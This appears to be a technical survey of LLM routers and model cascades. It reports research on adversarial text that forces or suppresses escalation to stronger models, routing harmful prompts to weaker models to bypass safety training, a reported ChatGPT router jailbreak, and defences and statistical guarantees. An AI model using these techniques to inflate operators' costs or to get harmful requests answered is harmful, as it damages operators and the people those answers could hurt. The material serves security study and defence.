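An attacker may want to raise the victim's costs, or to get the expensive model at the cheap price, which Shafran and colleagues call arbitrage. Suppose the strong model costs 5 cents per question when bought directly, and an app charges 2 cents, which is profitable because the weak model answers most questions. A user who gets the app to send every question to the strong model saves 3 cents on each, at the app's expense.

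Most attacks on language models are meant to change the answer, for example to make it false or harmful. But an arbitrage attacker wants the strong model's normal answer, and an attacker running up a bill may not care what the answer is.

The damage depends on how much of the traffic the attacker sends. If a tenth of all queries come from an attacker and all of them reach the strong model, a router set to ε = 20% will send 28% of all queries to the strong model. If the strong model costs 20 times as much per query as the weak one, the bill rises by about 32%.

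### Text that makes any query look hard

The attack raises the router's score for a query by adding a short text to it. The same text can work on any query, so the attacker has to prepare it only once. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, simply telling the router to treat a query as complex didn't work well. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) nevertheless treats such instructions as a real risk, and they may work better on routers built to follow instructions.

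The table shows how often the added text moved a query from the weak model to the strong one when the attacker knew the router's design and parameters. No query moved the other way.

| Router | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past queries | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorization | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
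| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 95% | 94% |

Shafran and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know the target router and prepares the text on a different one. With a separate text for each query, the success rate averaged 80% on open-ended questions, 63% on multiple choice and 75% on mathematics. Rates for individual pairs of routers ranged from 11% to 100%. All four routers were trained on the same data, which probably helped attacks on one work on another.

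Commercial routers better show what an attacker with no inside knowledge can do. Shafran and colleagues tried 40 texts, which they had prepared on the open routers, with 72 open-ended questions. On Unify, the texts moved between 79% and 91% of the weak model's queries to the strong one and multiplied the cost by about 1.7. OpenRouter normally sent 96% of the questions to a cheap model. Nine of the 40 texts made it send every question to GPT-4o, which cost more than eight times as much, but others had no effect.

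Attacks on NotDiamond succeeded least often, at rates of 15% to 21%. But NotDiamond already sent 82% of the questions to the strong model, which left only about 13 for an attack to move, so a 21% rate means fewer than three questions on average. The researchers excluded a fourth service, Martian, because it seemed to ignore their choice of models. These tests date from around late 2024, so they are weak evidence of how secure the same companies' routers are now.

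The attack generally didn't make the answers worse. In most of the experiments on open routers, the strong model was Llama 3.1 8B and the weak one was Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral has more parameters, but it scored 33% on the mathematics test, compared with 57% for Llama. With this pair, the attack raised the system's mathematics scores from 44–50% to 63–67%. With GPT-4 as the strong model, scores rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. On tests where the two models were about equally good, the scores barely changed. A model's response occasionally mentioned the jumbled characters in a question, but the model usually answered it anyway.

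### Sending queries to the weaker model

An attacker can also try to lower a query's score so that the router sends it to the weak model. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in both directions on the RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. Moving queries to the weak model was generally harder. On the Llama-based router, some of these attempts instead sent more queries to GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this to the added text making queries look more complex.

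The matrix factorization router was the exception. On 250 harmful prompts, the most effective attack redirected to Mixtral 92% of those that had been going to GPT-4o. The share of prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 43% to 73%, close to the 76% for Mixtral alone. In such a system, an attacker can avoid the strong model's safety training by getting the router to send harmful prompts to the weaker model.

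### Defences and their costs

The first attacks used text that looked like gibberish, which seemed easy to filter out. A filter can measure perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Shafran and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of mathematics questions. For one router, a suitable threshold caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones.

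They then prepared new texts that had to raise the score and also have ordinary perplexity. With one of these texts, the same filter caught none of the altered queries. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the filter averaged 0.66 to 0.71 on mathematics and 0.50 to 0.55 on the other two tests. Requiring ordinary perplexity made the attack less effective in some cases. On multiple-choice questions, its success rate fell from 90% to 59% for the similarity router and from 100% to 66% for BERT.

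Shafran and colleagues discuss two defences that use another large model, either to judge whether a query looks natural or to rewrite the query to remove odd text. Rewriting can make the answer worse, and both defences need an extra model call for every query. Suppose an answer from the weak model costs 1 unit and one from the strong model costs 20. A router that splits queries evenly costs 10.5 units per query on average, which saves 9.5 compared with using only the strong model. A defence that costs 5 units per query would cut the saving to 4.5.

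It takes fewer resources to monitor each user and set a separate threshold for anyone whose queries reach the strong model unusually often. This penalises people who really do ask hard questions, and the system can't judge new users until it has seen enough of their queries, which an attacker could exploit by opening many accounts.

*RerouteGuard* also introduces a trained detector that screens queries before they reach the router. It pairs each new query with several normal ones, judges whether the two queries in each pair are of the same kind, and takes a majority vote of those judgments. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that it detects over 99% of existing attacks, with an average false positive rate below 2.5%. As with guard models, if attacks are rare, most flagged queries will be legitimate, so sending flagged queries to the weak model would do less harm than blocking them.

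The 99% figure covers existing attacks, not new ones adapted to the detector. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) reports that its defence, ANTAP, held up much better under adaptive attack than routers that compare text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). But ANTAP chooses between software agents with different roles, so the result may not apply to choosing between a small and a large model.

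### Judging the topic instead of the difficulty

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, gave routers questions that a weak model could answer as well as a strong one. Three RouteLLM routers sent at least 98% of the simple arithmetic problems and nearly all the easy programming problems to the strong model. The default threshold may explain part of this, given the mismatch that Shafran and colleagues found. But the topic clearly mattered too, because adding words related to mathematics or programming to queries on other subjects changed an average of 98% of routing decisions.

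Two routers from Amazon Bedrock, a commercial service, did better on easy programming problems, sending 7% and 24% of them to the strong model, but they sent 64% and 70% of the simple arithmetic problems to it.

Harmful requests often went to the weak model. Of 50 such prompts, the matrix factorization router sent 4% to the strong model, BERT sent 8% and the Llama-based router sent 48%. Amazon's router for Anthropic models sent 10%, and its router for Meta models sent 69%. In one pair tested, the weak model, Mistral 7B, complied with every harmful prompt, while the strong model, GPT-4o, refused all those written in plain language. Kassem and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this routing. One possible reason is that people voting on two answers prefer a weak model's answer to a strong model's refusal.

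Some developers deliberately send suspicious requests to a less capable model, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. That can reduce the danger if the weaker model has less knowledge of the subject or also refuses, but a router built to save money doesn't check whether either is true. *RADE* (2026) proposes that routers also consider how serious a failure would be, and that the system still be able to escalate after the weak model has answered.

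Later commercial routers also seem to be poor judges of difficulty. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of them in 14 settings, on 800 questions in eight categories. The researchers, who work at the company Fastino Labs, used a measure called gamma, which compares pairs of questions:

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

*C* is the number of pairs in which the harder question went to the stronger model, and *D* is the number in which it went to the weaker one. No setting scored above 0.20, so the routers sent the harder question to the stronger model in at most about 60% of these pairs. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one source to the same model.

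The usual evaluation of routers encourages this because it rewards correct answers per dollar. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*)), where *a* is its ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. If the strong model has an ability of 2 and the weak model 0, the strong model's advantage is 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1 but only 4 points at a difficulty of 5, where both models usually fail. A router that maximises accuracy for a given cost therefore gains little accuracy by sending the hardest questions to the strong model. Wang, White and colleagues argue that it should do so anyway, because users would want the better model to try.

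None of the commercial routers beat a random choice between two well-chosen models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, at the same average cost. Their accuracy was between 1 and 10.5 percentage points lower, although the smallest gap was within the margin of error. Wang, White and colleagues also built a router that did respond to difficulty, but it was no more accurate than the random choice. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so there was little to gain from routing well.

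Random choice also has a security advantage that the study doesn't examine. Text added to a query can't change the strong model's expected share, which stays at ε. A user could still resend a question until the strong model answered it. The comparison used single questions from English-language benchmarks, so routing may be more useful in real conversations or with models that differ more.

Routers can also reinforce their own mistakes. If a router rarely sends a certain kind of question to the model that handles it best, its records will contain few examples of that model succeeding, and retraining on those records strengthens the original error. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* notes that an attacker could cause the same effect by sending selected queries, and that none of the systems it reviews addresses either problem.

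### The ChatGPT router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had not worked for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Partially Rolls Back GPT-5, Restores GPT-4o for Subscribers*, OpenAI then began changing the interface to show which model had answered.

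Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a news report of an attack on this router. Someone put a short request for a quick reply before a harmful question, and the router sent the combined prompt to a faster, less secure model, which answered the question.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for users of the free and low-cost Go plans, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports. An unsigned summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% but hurt daily user numbers because people preferred faster answers. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router at that point.

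By late October 2026, users mostly made the choice themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that lets paying users choose how much the model thinks. Free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, even when they select "Think" for a harder question. Business customers can control whether ChatGPT automatically thinks longer when they have chosen the fastest level.

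ChatGPT also still switches models when some users reach a limit. For example, when subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT moves them to GPT-5.6 at medium thinking. This kind of allowance limits how much each account can use the expensive model, however the user words a question.

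## A cascade that starts small and escalates

In a cascade, the small model answers first, and a decision module then judges whether the answer is good enough. The module has more information than a router, which receives only the question. But when the cascade stops early, the large model never receives the query, and in the usual design small models both write the answer and approve it. In experiments where attackers could inspect those small models, adding a short text to each query typically cut accuracy by about 70%.

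### How a cascade decides to stop

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) introduced the design that most later cascades follow. One of its cascades reads news headlines about gold and classifies the price trend as up, down, neutral or none. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answers first. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained to predict whether an answer is correct, then reads the headline and the answer and gives a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.96, the system returns the answer. Otherwise J1-Large, with 7.5 billion parameters, classifies the same headline, and the system returns its answer if the score is above 0.37. If that score is also too low, the system returns GPT-4's answer without scoring it.

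A search procedure chose the models, their order and both thresholds to maximize accuracy within a fixed average cost. The second threshold may be lower because rejecting J1-Large's answer leads to a GPT-4 call, which costs more than the J1-Large call that follows a rejected GPT-J answer. The cascade was about 1.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 alone, at a fifth of the cost. The paper's best-known figure, a saving of up to 98%, applies to cascades that only have to match the accuracy of the best single model.

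Instead of using a separate scorer, some cascades ask the small model how confident it is. Others have it answer several times and escalate if the answers disagree. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes an agreement-based method and AutoMix, in which the small model checks its own answer. An operator can also choose thresholds with a proven limit on errors, which the next section explains.

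### What an escalation costs

Every query pays for the small model, and escalated queries also pay for the large one. If *e* is the share of queries that escalate, the average cost is

$$C = c_{\text{small}} + e\,c_{\text{large}}$$

Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per query and the large one costs 20. If 30% of queries escalate, the cascade averages 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units per query. A router that sent the same 30% straight to the large model would average 6.7 units, because those queries would skip the small model. If every query escalates, the cascade costs 21 units per query, more than using the large model alone.

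This cascade saves money as long as fewer than 95% of queries escalate. That threshold is lower when the small model costs more relative to the large one. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small model that costs a fifth as much as the large one. Escalating every query then costs 1.2 times as much as using the large model alone, and the cascade saves money only if fewer than 80% of queries escalate.

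The decision module also adds to the cost of each query. DistilBERT's cost is small enough to ignore, but a module that costs 2 units per query would raise the average from 7 to 9. Published savings sometimes omit this cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* notes that one system's reported saving of up to 60% doesn't appear to include the cost of the reward model that chooses among its answers.

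### Forcing and suppressing escalation

In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li attacked cascades like FrugalGPT. Their attacker can't change the models or the rules, only add a short text to a query. A white-box attacker has access to the parameters of the small models and decision modules. A black-box attacker can probe the system from outside, or prepare the text on a different cascade and hope it works on the target.

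The attacker can try to force escalation or suppress it. Forcing escalation raises the owner's bill and slows the service, and on a large scale it could use up capacity that other customers need. It also violates control plane integrity, the property that Shafran and colleagues defined for routers. Suppressing escalation makes the system return the small model's answer when that answer is wrong or unsafe. This usually lowers the owner's costs, so someone who monitors only the bill would see an improvement.

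The small model and the decision module can each partly make up for a failure in the other. On the headlines test, a two-stage cascade was 78% accurate without an attack. Text aimed only at the small model reduced accuracy only to 69%, because the decision module detected many of the new errors and escalated 72% of queries instead of 55%. Text aimed only at the decision module reduced accuracy to 46.5%, and text aimed at both reduced it to 23%.

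### The largest effects and the typical ones

The experiments covered nine datasets, four kinds of task, 12 language models and 33 cascades, with 200 test queries per dataset. Most of the cascades appear only in the black-box tests. The detailed white-box results come from three cascades, two with two stages and one with three stages.

The table compares the largest effects that Sun and colleagues report with the medians for the two-stage cascades, calculated from their detailed results. All figures are relative changes.

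| White-box effect | Largest | Median, two-stage cascades |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 84.6% | 71% |
| Rise in token cost | 148.9% | 53% |
| Rise in execution time | 108.9% | 38% |

The largest fall in accuracy was from 81% to 12.5%, on the SQuAD 2.0 reading test. The typical fall was not much smaller, so the damage doesn't depend on one unusual test. The largest increases in cost are less representative. The accuracy figures come from a version of the attack that suppressed escalation, and the cost figures come from one that forced it.

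The attack also raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 3% to 82%, or by 79 percentage points. In the three-stage cascade, the share rose from 2% to 69%. Sun and colleagues report that jailbreak success rose by up to 81.4%, but that figure is the relative fall in the share of harmful requests that the cascade blocked, from 97% to 18%.

Even random text lowered accuracy on the two-stage cascades by 5.5 to 15.5 points. On SQuAD 2.0, where token cost rose the most, random text raised it from 102 to 215. The deliberate attack raised it to 255, so much of that increase required no skill. Random text likely had this effect because the decision module had learned from ordinary queries and escalated unfamiliar ones.

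Forcing escalation never made a two-stage cascade more expensive than sending every query to the large model, which would have cost 277 on SQuAD 2.0. Across the tests, the attack escalated between 83.5% and 91.5% of queries, which removed most of the savings but did not reach the worst case. In the example where the small model costs 1 unit per query and the large model costs 20, escalating 90% of queries would cost an average of 19 units per query.

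### Cascades the attacker couldn't inspect

For the black-box tests, Sun and colleagues prepared text on one cascade and used it unchanged on others. When at least two of the three components differed, accuracy in two-stage cascades of open models fell by 36% to 55%. Accuracy for one pair fell from 82.5% to 48%.

The text had less effect on cascades of commercial models, where accuracy fell by 17% to 25%. In one cascade, Grok-3-mini answered first and Claude Opus 4.5 took the escalated queries. The cascade's accuracy fell from 94% to 74.5%. With the same text added, Opus alone scored 88% and Grok-3-mini alone scored 71%, so the cascade did only slightly better than Grok-3-mini alone. The decision modules in these commercial cascades were still small open models.

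In the paper's own results, the attack lowered the cost of every commercial cascade by 10% to 45%, although the paper says that it raised the cost. The cost fell because the text had been prepared to suppress escalation. A few open cascades became more expensive, by up to 59%. The black-box tests didn't include text prepared to force escalation, so they are weak evidence that an outsider could raise costs this way.

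Sun and colleagues also suggest that adding stages creates more weaknesses, citing a three-stage cascade whose accuracy fell by 83%. That cascade shared its first and last models with the one they had used to prepare the text. Four of the other open three-stage cascades lost only 21% to 23%, so the number of stages doesn't explain the difference.

### Whether the weakness is structural

Sun and colleagues argue that the weakness comes from the structure of cascades and not from particular models. Their argument compares a cascade with its own large model. The two systems give the same answer to every query that escalates, so they can differ only on queries that stop early. For two stages, the difference in error rates is

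$$\text{error}_{\text{cascade}} - \text{error}_{\text{large}} = s\,(e_{\text{small}} - e_{\text{large}})$$

Here *s* is the share of queries that stop early, and the two error rates on the right are measured only on those queries. If 70% of queries stop early, and the small model is wrong on 8% of them and the large model on 5%, the cascade makes 2.1 more errors per 100 queries than the large model alone. An attacker can increase *s*, widen the gap between the two error rates, or do both. If 80% of queries stop early, and the small model is wrong on 70% of them and the large model on 20%, the cascade makes 40 more errors per 100.

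The equation is always true, but it implies that a cascade is less accurate than its large model only if the large model does at least as well as the small one on the queries that stop early, and better at some stage. Sun and colleagues call this a mild condition, but it can fail even without an attack, because a good decision module keeps the small model's correct answers, including some that the large model would get wrong. In the FrugalGPT study, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model was right on about 6% of the headlines. One of Sun and colleagues' cascades scored 78% before the attack, while its large model alone scored 76%, a difference of only four headlines.

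The assumption is much more plausible under attack, because the added text harms the small model more than the large one. On the headlines test, it reduced the small model's accuracy from 48% to 16% and the large model's from 76% to 63%. But the researchers chose that text to defeat the cascade, so the comparison doesn't show how well the large model would resist text designed specifically against it.

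The decision module largely determines how a failure of the small model affects the whole system. In one set of tests, researchers kept the same small and large models, GPT-2 and Phi-3-medium, and changed only the decision module. They had prepared the text to target the version whose decision module used BERT.

| Decision module | Accuracy before and after | Token cost before and after | Correct decisions after |
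|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78% → 21% | 10.4 → 9.3 | 18% |
| DistilBERT | 79.5% → 28.5% | 13.5 → 8.6 | 32.5% |
| GPT-2 | 76% → 43% | 10.8 → 13.7 | 55% |
| ALBERT | 75% → 52% | 12.1 → 19.2 | 67% |

With ALBERT, another small text classifier, the cascade kept more than twice as much accuracy as with BERT, but its cost rose by 59%. A decision module that resists the attack detects the small model's wrong answers and escalates those queries, which limits the loss of accuracy but raises the cost.

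Even a decision module that always correctly detected whether the small model was right would still have this problem. Under the attack above, the cascade would be at least 63% accurate, because every query that the large model could answer would either escalate or already have a correct answer. But the small model would be right on only 16% of queries, so 84% would escalate. At 1 unit for the small model and 20 for the large one, the average cost would be 17.8 units. To protect both accuracy and cost, the owner also needs a small model that is hard to mislead.

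A larger decision module might be harder to fool, but Sun and colleagues didn't test one. It would also reduce the savings, and it could still miss convincing errors, as checkers do.

### Filters and monitoring

Sun and colleagues tested four general defences on the headlines cascade, and none restored accuracy to its original 78%. Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the added text raised accuracy under attack only from 23% to 29%. Three filters that detect suspicious text and cut words from the end of the query did better. The filter for unpredictable text raised accuracy to 42%, the one for unusual characters to 50%, and the one for words that break into unusually short tokens to 41.5%.

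Stricter filter settings stopped more attacks but also wrongly altered more normal queries. At their strictest settings, the short-token filter stopped about 79% of attacks and wrongly altered 46% of normal queries, while the unusual-character filter stopped about a quarter of attacks and wrongly altered 6.5% of normal queries. The attack in these tests wasn't designed to get past the filters, so an attacker who knew about them might do better, as attackers did against filters for routers.

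Sun and colleagues recommend better-calibrated decision modules, tests under attack and monitoring for abnormal escalation. An owner needs to watch for unusually low escalation as well as high, because one attack on the headlines test reduced escalation from 55% to 21% of queries. An owner could also send a random 2% of the approved answers to the large model for comparison. At 30% escalation, this would add only about 0.28 units per query, and the wording of a query could not affect whether its answer was chosen for the check.

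### Training a small model to know when it is wrong

Small models are often confident in wrong answers, and a cascade that relies on their confidence then stops too early. Rabanser and colleagues address this with Gatekeeper, an extra round of training for the small model. It minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{right}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first penalty applies where the small model is right and trains it to be more confident. The second applies where it is wrong and pushes its probabilities towards an even spread. If the model gives a wrong option 70% on a four-option question, training moves all four probabilities towards 25%. The system then escalates any query where the model's confidence is below a threshold. For longer text, it decides by how spread out the probabilities are, averaged over the tokens.

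Rabanser and colleagues score a cascade by how much better its escalations are than random ones. Suppose the small model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the large model answers 80, including those same 60. Escalating 20 questions at random gives 64 correct answers on average. If all 20 come from the small model's 40 errors, the average is 70. A cascade that gets 67 achieves half of the possible gain over random escalation. The full score combines this comparison across all escalation rates, on a scale where 0 means no better than random and 1 means ideal.

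With Gemma 2B as the small model and Gemma 7B as the large one, the score was up to 7 times that of the untrained small model on an easier set of science questions and up to 10 times on a harder set. These multiples can be misleading when the starting score is low, since a rise from 0.05 to 0.5 is tenfold. Telling the small model to be less confident when unsure, or to answer "N", didn't reliably help.

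Training the small model to escalate better can make it worse at its main job. A low α emphasises caution, which improves escalation but makes the model somewhat worse at difficult questions. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) measured this loss in image recognition in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*. With the confidence threshold fixed at 0.7 and α at 0.1, the escalation score was 0.861 and the cascade was 58.4% accurate. When α was 0.9, the score fell to 0.686 and accuracy rose to 92.2%. The large model alone was 94.1% accurate.

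Like Gatekeeper's gains, the savings of COREA, the confidence-based pair of models mentioned earlier, come from tests without an attacker.

Calibration can also fail when inputs are merely of poor quality. When Mitra and colleagues added noise to the images, the escalation score fell from 0.686 to about 0.35. At the mildest noise level, the large model was still 84% accurate and the small one 67%. But the cascade escalated the wrong images and lost about 19 points of accuracy that it could have recovered. When the images got gradually worse over a sequence of frames, the escalation rate fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, when it should have risen. The cascade's answers also changed less from frame to frame, which could be mistaken for reliability.

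In the language cascades, random text instead increased escalation. Those systems used a separate decision module, while Gatekeeper uses the small model's own confidence, and the inputs also differed. An owner therefore can't assume that a cascade will escalate unfamiliar input. Mitra and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold when inputs are degraded. If that adjustment made the cascade escalate more, an attacker could degrade inputs on purpose to raise the owner's bill.

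## A cascade of judges with a statistical guarantee

A cascade's owner usually picks a confidence threshold that worked on past queries, with no guarantee that it will keep working. With enough labelled examples, the owner can choose a threshold that comes with a proven limit on errors. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) did this for a cascade of models that judge other models' answers. The limit applies only to the items the cascade judges, and in the paper's main tests it left between 37% and 57% of all items unjudged.

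Developers often compare two chatbots by asking which of their answers people would prefer. Hiring people to compare a million pairs is impractical, so many developers use a large model such as GPT-4 as the judge. The cascade starts with Mistral 7B and moves to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 if the previous model's confidence is too low. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the cascade gives no judgment.

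The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people on the items the system judges, and δ, the acceptable chance that calibration produces thresholds that let the disagreement rate exceed α. With α = 15% and δ = 10%, calibration has at least a 90% chance of producing a system that agrees with people on at least 85% of the items it judges.

### Confidence from simulated annotators

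The probability a judge assigns to its verdict is a poor measure of confidence. On AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot answers, Mistral's probabilities differed from its rate of agreement with people by 37 percentage points on average, and GPT-4's by 22.

Jung and colleagues instead have the judge imitate several people. Each prompt shows it a few pairs that one person has labelled and asks it to predict that person's verdict on the new pair. The system repeats this with examples from *N* people, usually five, and averages the probabilities for each verdict *y*. The highest average is the confidence:

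$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \text{examples from person } j)$$

If the five prompts assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 to the first answer, the judge chooses it with a confidence of only 0.62.

This reduced the average gap to 7.5 points for Mistral and 9.5 for GPT-4. But when the researchers gave the examples random labels, GPT-4's gap still fell to 11.3 points. Most of GPT-4's improvement therefore seems to come from averaging several prompts rather than from imitating real people.

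The method is weaker at telling good verdicts from bad ones. When one verdict that people agreed with was compared with one that they didn't, GPT-4's confidence was higher for the first about 72% of the time and Mistral's about 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Choosing a threshold on labelled examples

To test a threshold, the developer takes the labelled items on which the judge's confidence is at or above it and counts the disagreements with people. Suppose there are 500 such items and 60 disagreements, a rate of 12%. The true rate could be higher, because the 500 items are only a sample. The upper bound is the highest true rate *R* at which 60 or fewer disagreements would still occur at least 5% of the time:

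$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(500, R) \le 60) \ge 0.05\} \approx 14.7\%$$

Here Bin(500, *R*) is the number of disagreements among 500 items when each has probability *R*. The threshold meets a limit of 20% but would fail a limit of 14%, even though the observed rate is 12%. With 6 disagreements among 50 items, the observed rate would be the same, but the bound would be about 22% and the threshold would fail both limits.

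A lower threshold lets the judge handle more items, so the developer wants the lowest one that passes. But each test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. If 100 thresholds all broke the limit and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be more than 99%. Real tests share items, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Jung and colleagues avoid this by testing thresholds in a fixed order. They start with a very strict one, such as 0.999, move down and stop at the first failure. Suppose the thresholds 0.95 and 0.90 truly meet the limit and 0.85 doesn't. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if 0.85 passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The chance of a bad choice is therefore at most 5%, however many thresholds come later in the list. The developer has to fix the list before looking at the labels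 and can't skip a failure.

The paper justifies this order by saying that disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that agreement doesn't always rise with the judge's confidence. They consider this a weakness in the guarantee and train a separate network to rank the items better. But the argument about 0.85 doesn't need agreement to rise steadily with confidence. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) also states that testing in a fixed order with early stopping doesn't require a steady rise. A poor ranking can stop the search early, so the system judges fewer items, but the limit still holds.

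For the full cascade, the developer calibrates Mistral first, then GPT-3.5 on the items Mistral passed on, and then GPT-4 on the rest. Each judge gets a third of δ. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays within the limit if all three do. With δ = 10%, each judge has a 3.3% chance of failing, and the bound in the example rises only from 14.7% to about 15.0%.

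### How much the cascade judged, and at what cost

Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on summaries (TL;DR), real chatbot conversations (ChatArena) and a curated benchmark for judges (Auto-J). They used about 400 to 500 labelled items for calibration, set δ to 10% and repeated each test with 1,000 random splits of the data. The three columns for the judges show shares of the judged items.

| Test | Required agreement | Items judged | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Runs that met the requirement |
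|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 28.3% | 28.2% | 43.5% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena | 85% | 63.2% | 23.7% | 58.8% | 17.5% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 49.3% | 21.8% | 28.9% | 90.2% |

On ChatArena, the cascade agreed with people on 85.8% of the items it judged, while GPT-4 agreed on 78.5% when it judged everything. Mistral judged about 15% of all items. Its share in the table is higher because the table leaves out items the cascade declined to judge.

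The margin for sampling error was necessary. When the researchers used GPT-4 alone and required only that the observed disagreement rate be below the limit, just 54% of the ChatArena runs met the requirement. GPT-4 judged 60.9% of the items in that test, so the cascade achieved its guarantee without reducing coverage (the share of items judged).

Any such system has to decline some items if its judge is wrong too often. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on a share μ of all items. Even if it could identify its mistakes perfectly, it would have to decline enough of them to bring the rate down to α. Kotte gives the minimum share as

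$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

For GPT-4 on ChatArena, μ is 21.5% and α is 15%, so it must decline at least about 8% of items. It declined 39% because its confidence didn't separate good verdicts from bad ones well enough. A better confidence measure could let it judge many of the items it declined.

The savings depend on the required agreement. At 80%, with one prompt per judge, the cascade judged 77.6% of the ChatArena items for 21.5% of the cost of using GPT-4 to judge them all. A cascade without GPT-4 judged 68.3% for 12.6% of that cost. At 85%, the original cascade judged 60.9% for 65.5% of the cost, which is slightly more per judged item than using GPT-4 alone. Declined items are expensive because they go through all three judges.

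With five prompts per judge, as in the table, coverage on ChatArena rose from 60.9% to 63.2%, but the cost rose to 2.85 times that of a single pass with GPT-4. The paper's claimed saving of 40% is relative to GPT-4 using the same number of prompts. These cost figures include only calls to OpenAI's models, not the cost of running Mistral.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't cover declined items, which tend to be harder for people too. On ChatArena, 90% of annotators on average agreed with the majority on judged items, compared with 82% on declined ones. A developer who compares two chatbots using only the judged items may therefore miss differences that appear in close cases.

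The limit also applies to an average over the judged items. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of general questions but only 40% of medical ones, and a tenth of the questions are medical, its overall agreement is still 85%.

As with a router's threshold, the calibration items must resemble the items the system will judge. Suppose the judge, when confident, agrees with people on 95% of clear cases and 65% of close ones. If 80% of the calibration items are clear cases, agreement is 89%. If only half of the later items are clear cases, agreement falls to 80%, although the judge hasn't changed. Such a mismatch can easily happen because, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out, developers often build calibration sets to study a judge's errors, while test data reflect realistic use.

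Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. They required 85% agreement, and 91% of runs still met that requirement, with coverage of 55.4%. But the change was mild, since all the conversations came from ChatArena.

Adversaries can cause larger changes, for example by submitting an answer that Mistral confidently prefers, which prevents escalation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges were poor at telling harmful answers from harmless ones when attacks had produced the answers. That study concerned verdicts about harm, but preference judges may have similar trouble with unfamiliar text.

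The guarantee covers agreement with human labels, which can be wrong. If 10% of the labels on judged items are wrong and the verdicts match 85% of the labels, between 75% and 95% of the verdicts could be right. Annotators can also agree on a flawed answer. In one of the paper's examples, Mistral and all the annotators chose the longer of two answers about the inventor Nikola Tesla, even though it called him "she".

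The original method also compares only two answers at a time. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees cover only pairs and addresses judging among more than two options.

### Guarantees for cascades that answer questions

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to two models that answer questions. The system declines to answer if neither model is confident enough. *LEC* chooses both confidence thresholds together so that, on the calibration questions, the number of accepted errors plus one is at most α times the number of accepted answers. With 60 errors among 500 accepted answers, the lowest error limit α that meets this condition is 61/500, or 12.2%, compared with 14.7% under the earlier method.

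LEC's lower figure comes with a weaker guarantee. LEC keeps the error rate within the limit on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, while *Trust or Escalate* also limits the chance of drawing a set that lets the error rate exceed the limit. LEC assumes that calibration and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when both are random samples from the same source.

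With an error limit of 5% on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B alone could answer 20.3% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B alone could answer 33.4%. Together they answered only 33.9%, but the smaller model supplied about half of the accepted answers. The guarantee failed when the two models were calibrated separately, probably because the second model received the harder questions.

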